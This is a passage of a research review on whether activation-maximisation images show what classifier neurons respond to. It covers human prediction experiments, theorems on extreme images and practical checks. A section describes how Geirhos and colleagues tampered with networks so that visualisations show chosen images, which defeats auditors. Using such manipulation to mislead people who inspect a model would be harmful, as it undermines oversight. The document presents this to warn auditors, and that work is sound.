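For activation maximisation, none of the papers behind these alternatives includes the deep image prior in its experiments. Fel and colleagues restrict their benchmark to methods without learned priors, because a trained generator would automatically score well on realism. The deep image prior would have qualified. For inversion, Shirakawa and colleagues compared it directly with a trained generator, but on only three images.

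A fair comparison of priors would use one classifier and run every search until it reached the same logit. Other classifiers could then label the images, as in Fel and colleagues' benchmark. It would also be useful to test a robust classifier. A plain pixel search already gives recognisable images for such a classifier, so anything that appears only with the deep image prior would probably come from the generator.

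## Whether the image shows what the neuron responds to

Treating a recognisable class image as a picture of what the neuron responds to combines three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. For an image that maximises the "black swan" neuron, the *activation* claim is that the image strongly activates the neuron. The *resemblance* claim is that the image has the features through which ordinary photographs activate the neuron. The *prediction* claim is that a person who has seen the image can predict how the neuron will respond to new photographs, such as one in which someone has painted the swan's beak black.

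The search maximises the neuron's activation, but it doesn't ensure that the image activates the neuron in the same way as real photographs do. This is true even when an image prior makes the result look more like a photograph.

Optimised images can also produce activity far above the normal range. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images for a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region that responds to faces, the predicted activity was about four times as high for their images as for a photograph of a face. They regard these images as extreme stimuli, not typical examples. The method was still informative, because the images for successive visual areas showed larger and more complex patterns, as expected from the real brain.

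An image that resembles the photographs that activate a neuron may still not help a viewer predict the neuron's responses. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, give the example of a classifier whose training photographs show every cow on grass. If a neuron responds only to the grass, a realistic image of a cow on grass resembles the photographs that activate it, but a viewer would probably conclude that the neuron detects cows.

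### Can people predict the neuron's response?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested the prediction claim on GoogLeNet (also known as Inception-V1). The paper used the method of Olah and colleagues from the previous section to maximise the average activation of whole channels in the intermediate layers.

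In each trial, participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. As a guide, they had nine images that strongly activate the channel and nine that do the opposite. These were either optimised images or photographs from ImageNet. Participants in a control condition had no guide.

Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs, but did little better than chance without either as a guide. With photographs they were also more confident and, when they answered correctly, almost four seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of photographs. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference, and neither did using channels that seemed especially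 easy to interpret.

One objection is that the test favours photographs, because the images participants are asked about are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to explain how a network treats natural images. But the guide and the correct answer could also share a background or a type of scene, so participants could match them without knowing which part activated the channel.

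Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues removed this shortcut in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered by a 90×90-pixel square. One square reduced the channel's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. Someone who knows which feature causes the response should be able to do this by checking which copy still shows it.

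They recruited 323 people online, with 50 for each type of guide in the main experiment. Besides optimised images and photographs, they tried a mixture of the two, and photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in both studies, plus or minus two standard errors. Guessing would give 50%.

| Guide | Strong or weak photograph, 10 people | Same task, 23 people | Same task with one guide image | Which covered copy |
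|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 82 ± 4 | 72 ± 4 | 64 ± 5 | 67 ± 4 |
| Photographs | 92 ± 2 | 91 ± 3 | 73 ± 4 | 66–67 |
| No guide | near 50 | – | – | 60 ± 3 |

Photographs no longer gave the best results in the covering task, which suggests that matching scenes had helped in the earlier task. But optimised images didn't give the best results either, and the mixture and the blurred photographs did no better. Olah and colleagues had argued that optimisation separates what causes a neuron's response from what merely accompanies it in photographs. If viewers could use that information, optimised images should have given the best results here.

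Participants did better with any of the guides than with none, but not by much. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, a rule that needs no guide, gave the right answer 63% of the time. The two lead researchers, who knew the task very well, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points above the online participants, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters. A few channels were easy, most had results close to the average, and one was clearly below chance. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation.

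Newer classifiers don't seem to make the task easier. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) reports similar experiments on nine models. Neither larger models nor larger training sets helped people, and the latest models appeared harder to interpret than some older ones.

### Networks altered to produce misleading images

Geirhos and colleagues altered networks so that the optimised images had nothing to do with how the networks treat photographs. In GoogLeNet, they added a small circuit. Suppose that neuron F responds to feathers and neuron D to doughnuts. A detector E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualisation search. The new neuron A computes

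$$A = \max(0,\; D - kE) + \max(0,\; F + kE - k)$$

where k is a large constant, say 100. A photograph of a feather might give F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1. The first term is then 0 and the second is 8, so A has the same value as the feather neuron. During a search E is 0, which makes the second term 0 and leaves A equal to D. The search therefore produces a doughnut for a neuron that responds to feathers in photographs.

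The detector was a small network trained on ImageNet photographs and on images saved at many stages of the search. It classified 99.49% of new images correctly. After adding the circuit to every output neuron, the researchers could shuffle the class images at will, and GoogLeNet's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made the search produce the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter that contains the picture.

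Their other method needs no detector, because optimised images usually activate a neuron much more strongly than any photograph does. They added a branch that outputs zero for every photograph but dominates when the activation rises above the natural range. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 channels then produced nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy didn't change. With a small adjustment, the method also worked on a robustly trained ResNet-50, whose accuracy fell by 0.14 percentage points.

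*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a way to do this by retraining the network's existing weights, without adding any parts. The training aims to shape the gradients in a chosen region of image space so that the search ends at a chosen picture, and to keep the network's activations close to the original ones.

All of this requires someone to tamper with the network, so it matters most to an outside auditor. Geirhos and colleagues advise auditors not to rely on optimised images if somebody else trained the network. More generally, the experiments show that a neuron's behaviour on photographs doesn't determine what a search will find.

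### How an unaltered classifier processes the images

Geirhos and colleagues compared activations throughout an ordinary GoogLeNet to find out whether something similar happens without tampering. They picked ten classes at random and made ten images for each class's output neuron. If a generated image activates the neuron through the same features as photographs do, it should also produce similar activations in earlier layers.

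For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for a class image and those for photographs of the same class. They then rescaled this correlation so that 1 is typical of two photographs from the same class and 0 is typical of two photographs from different classes. For example, if those typical correlations were 0.30 and 0.20, a class image with a correlation of 0.21 would score 0.1.

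The scores were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, an image made for a "cat" neuron was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizza were.

The classifier's unfamiliarity with such images does not fully explain the difference. When Geirhos and colleagues tested photographs from two other collections, including one containing only objects outside the ImageNet classes, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other through most of the network.

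They conclude that class images don't explain how the network processes natural images. This is good evidence against the resemblance claim for one classifier and one visualisation method, but the size of the problem is less certain. The two reference values are probably close together in some layers, since the researchers left out only layers where the values differed by less than 0.01. Rescaling then magnifies small differences.

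A low score doesn't make an image useless either. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people who saw optimised images predicted channel responses well above chance. Those images were for intermediate channels rather than output neurons, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but an image may help people recognise what a neuron responds to without looking like a photograph of it.

A high score on this test wouldn't prove that the image shows what the neuron responds to, because the realistic cow on grass would also score highly even though it misleads the viewer about the neuron.

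### What a maximum can and can't reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how well a viewer could predict a neuron's response to any other image, given only the images that activate it most and least and the activations they produce. Their theorems assume that every pixel value and the neuron's activation lie between 0 and 1.

Two pixels are enough to show the difficulty. Consider these neurons:

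$$f(x) = 0.9\,x_1 - 0.1\,x_2 + 0.1, \qquad g(x) = 0.1\,x_1 - 0.9\,x_2 + 0.9$$

Both f and g reach their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), so a perfect search returns the same images for both. But f responds mainly to a bright left pixel and g mainly to a dark right one. For the all-white image (1, 1), f gives 0.9 and g gives 0.1.

Without any information, a viewer can always guess halfway between the lowest and highest activation, and will never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorems show how much one must know about the neuron to be sure of doing better:

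| What the viewer knows about the neuron | Theorems | What the two extreme images guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network, even one trained to minimise its average error | 1 and 2 | No improvement on the halfway guess, and no way to tell whether a new image is closer to the maximum or the minimum |
| It consists of linear pieces, or brighter pixels only ever push it in one direction | 1 and 2 | The same |
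| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its points) | 2 and 3 | Errors of at least a quarter of the range remain possible, and the closer-to-which question stays open |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | 4 and 5 | No improvement if L is at least twice the average slope between the two extremes |
| It is linear with two inputs, plus a constant | 6 and 7 | No improvement if the extremes are at (1, 0) and (0, 1), in either order |
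| It is linear with one input, plus a constant, or is itself constant | 8 | Perfect prediction |

For the cases without a guarantee, Geirhos and colleagues prove that for practically any neuron and any way of interpreting the images, another neuron of the same type has the same extreme images but does not fit the interpretation. These are worst cases, and they leave open how often ordinary training produces such pairs. The theorems also cover errors on every possible image, including static, while most users care only about photographs, but the altered networks show that the failure can affect photographs too.

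The human experiments are consistent with the theorems, because people can be right about many real neurons without a guarantee that they are right about any particular one.

If simple neurons are easier to infer from their extremes, people should do better on them. Geirhos and colleagues tested this using earlier results from human participants on 84 neurons or channels of GoogLeNet. People tended to do better when the gradient changed direction less at the start of the search (a rank correlation of −0.36). But another measure of linearity, based on the whole search, showed no relationship with their performance, and the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

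### What applies to the deep image prior

Borowski, Zimmermann, Geirhos and their colleagues used Olah and colleagues' method. None of them tested the deep image prior, so their results apply to it only where the reasoning doesn't depend on which prior is used.

The theorems don't exactly cover a search with a generator, because it doesn't find the true maximum over all images, but the argument about extremes still applies in a slightly different form. The search measures the neuron only on the images that the generator produces along the way. If two neurons respond identically to those images and to very similar ones, the search returns the same result for both, however differently they respond to photographs.

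The altered networks are a risk here too. Somebody could train the detector on images from untrained generators, which look quite different from photographs at the start of a search. Geirhos and colleagues' detector might miss these images, although it worked just as well when they switched off the random transformations in their searches. The branch added to ResNet-50 is easier to avoid, because it needs an activation above the natural range. A search that stops at an activation typical of photographs wouldn't trigger it, but one that aims for a logit of 300, as the released notebook does, might.

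The percentages don't carry over to images made with the deep image prior. Suppressing fine patterns might help people identify the important feature, but it might also make prediction worse if those patterns still cause much of the activation. The scores from GoogLeNet's layers don't carry over either, since activations may depend strongly on the texture and colours that each prior produces.

The class images published by Ulyanov and colleagues are evidence only for the activation claim, and that evidence is incomplete without the logits. Having only one image per class would also make prediction harder. Borowski and colleagues' participants were right only 64% of the time with one guide image.

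A human test of these images would need a different control, because the published ones are for output neurons, which have labels. Anyone who reads the label "black swan" can guess that the neuron prefers black swans to other objects. The control group should therefore see only the label, and the questions should be about details, such as whether the beak or the water affects the neuron more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a suitable framework, an online study of MACO with 191 participants. The study compared MACO with transparency, MACO without it, the method of Olah and colleagues, and no images. Another group could see images made with the deep image prior.

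### Checking one output neuron

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses, and other methods to confirm them. Carloni, for example, used activation maximisation to look for biases in classifiers of everyday photographs. If the image for a "black swan" neuron showed dark feathers, red beaks and rippling water, someone could then test whether the neuron responds to each of them.

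A good first step is to take a large set of photographs that the classifier wasn't trained on, sort them by the neuron's logit, and check whether red beaks and water are common among those with the highest logits. It also helps to look at black swans with a low logit and other objects with a high one. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people did better when they saw weakly activating images as well as strongly activating ones.

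This comparison should also include the class image's logit and softmax probability, because the image may be exaggerated or may also activate the neurons for similar classes.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) compares optimised images with typical photographs for directions in a network's activations that represent concepts such as "cat" or "boat". The two were consistent for six concepts. This is a useful sign, but it relies on visual judgement, and photographs can be ambiguous too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a photograph of a bird on a branch doesn't show whether the neuron responds to the bird or the branch.

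Separating the two requires changing the feature and measuring the logit again. To test the beak, one could write down a prediction, then cover the beak in 100 new photographs and cover an equally large patch elsewhere on the bird in copies of the same photographs. The comparison patch should be on the bird because covering any part of the main object may lower the logit. If covering the beak lowers the logit by 3 on average and covering the other patch lowers it by 0.5, the beak matters. If both lower it by 3, the test gives no reason to single out the beak. Painting the beak black would test its colour separately, and photographs of black swans on grass would test the effect of the water.

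Such variations are easy to generate, but using generated images can distort the measurement. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reports that hidden-layer neurons in several classifiers respond less to generated images than to matching real ones. A generated swan without a red beak should therefore be compared with a generated swan that has one, rather than with a photograph.

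As with inversion, repeating the search with several seeds and at least one other prior helps to show which features are worth testing. However, if the neuron responds to several kinds of image, a genuine feature may appear with only some seeds. Even if red beaks appear in every image, they still need to be tested, because all the searches maximise the same neuron and could exploit the same quirk.

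Finally, one can repeat Geirhos and colleagues' comparison of activations with a control for the generator's style. For the control, one fits the untrained generator to photographs of black swans, without the classifier, and stops while its output still looks as smooth as the class image. If these fitted photographs also score low in the early and middle layers, the generator's style could explain the class image's low score. If they score high and the class image scores low, the class image probably activates the neuron in a way that real swans don't.
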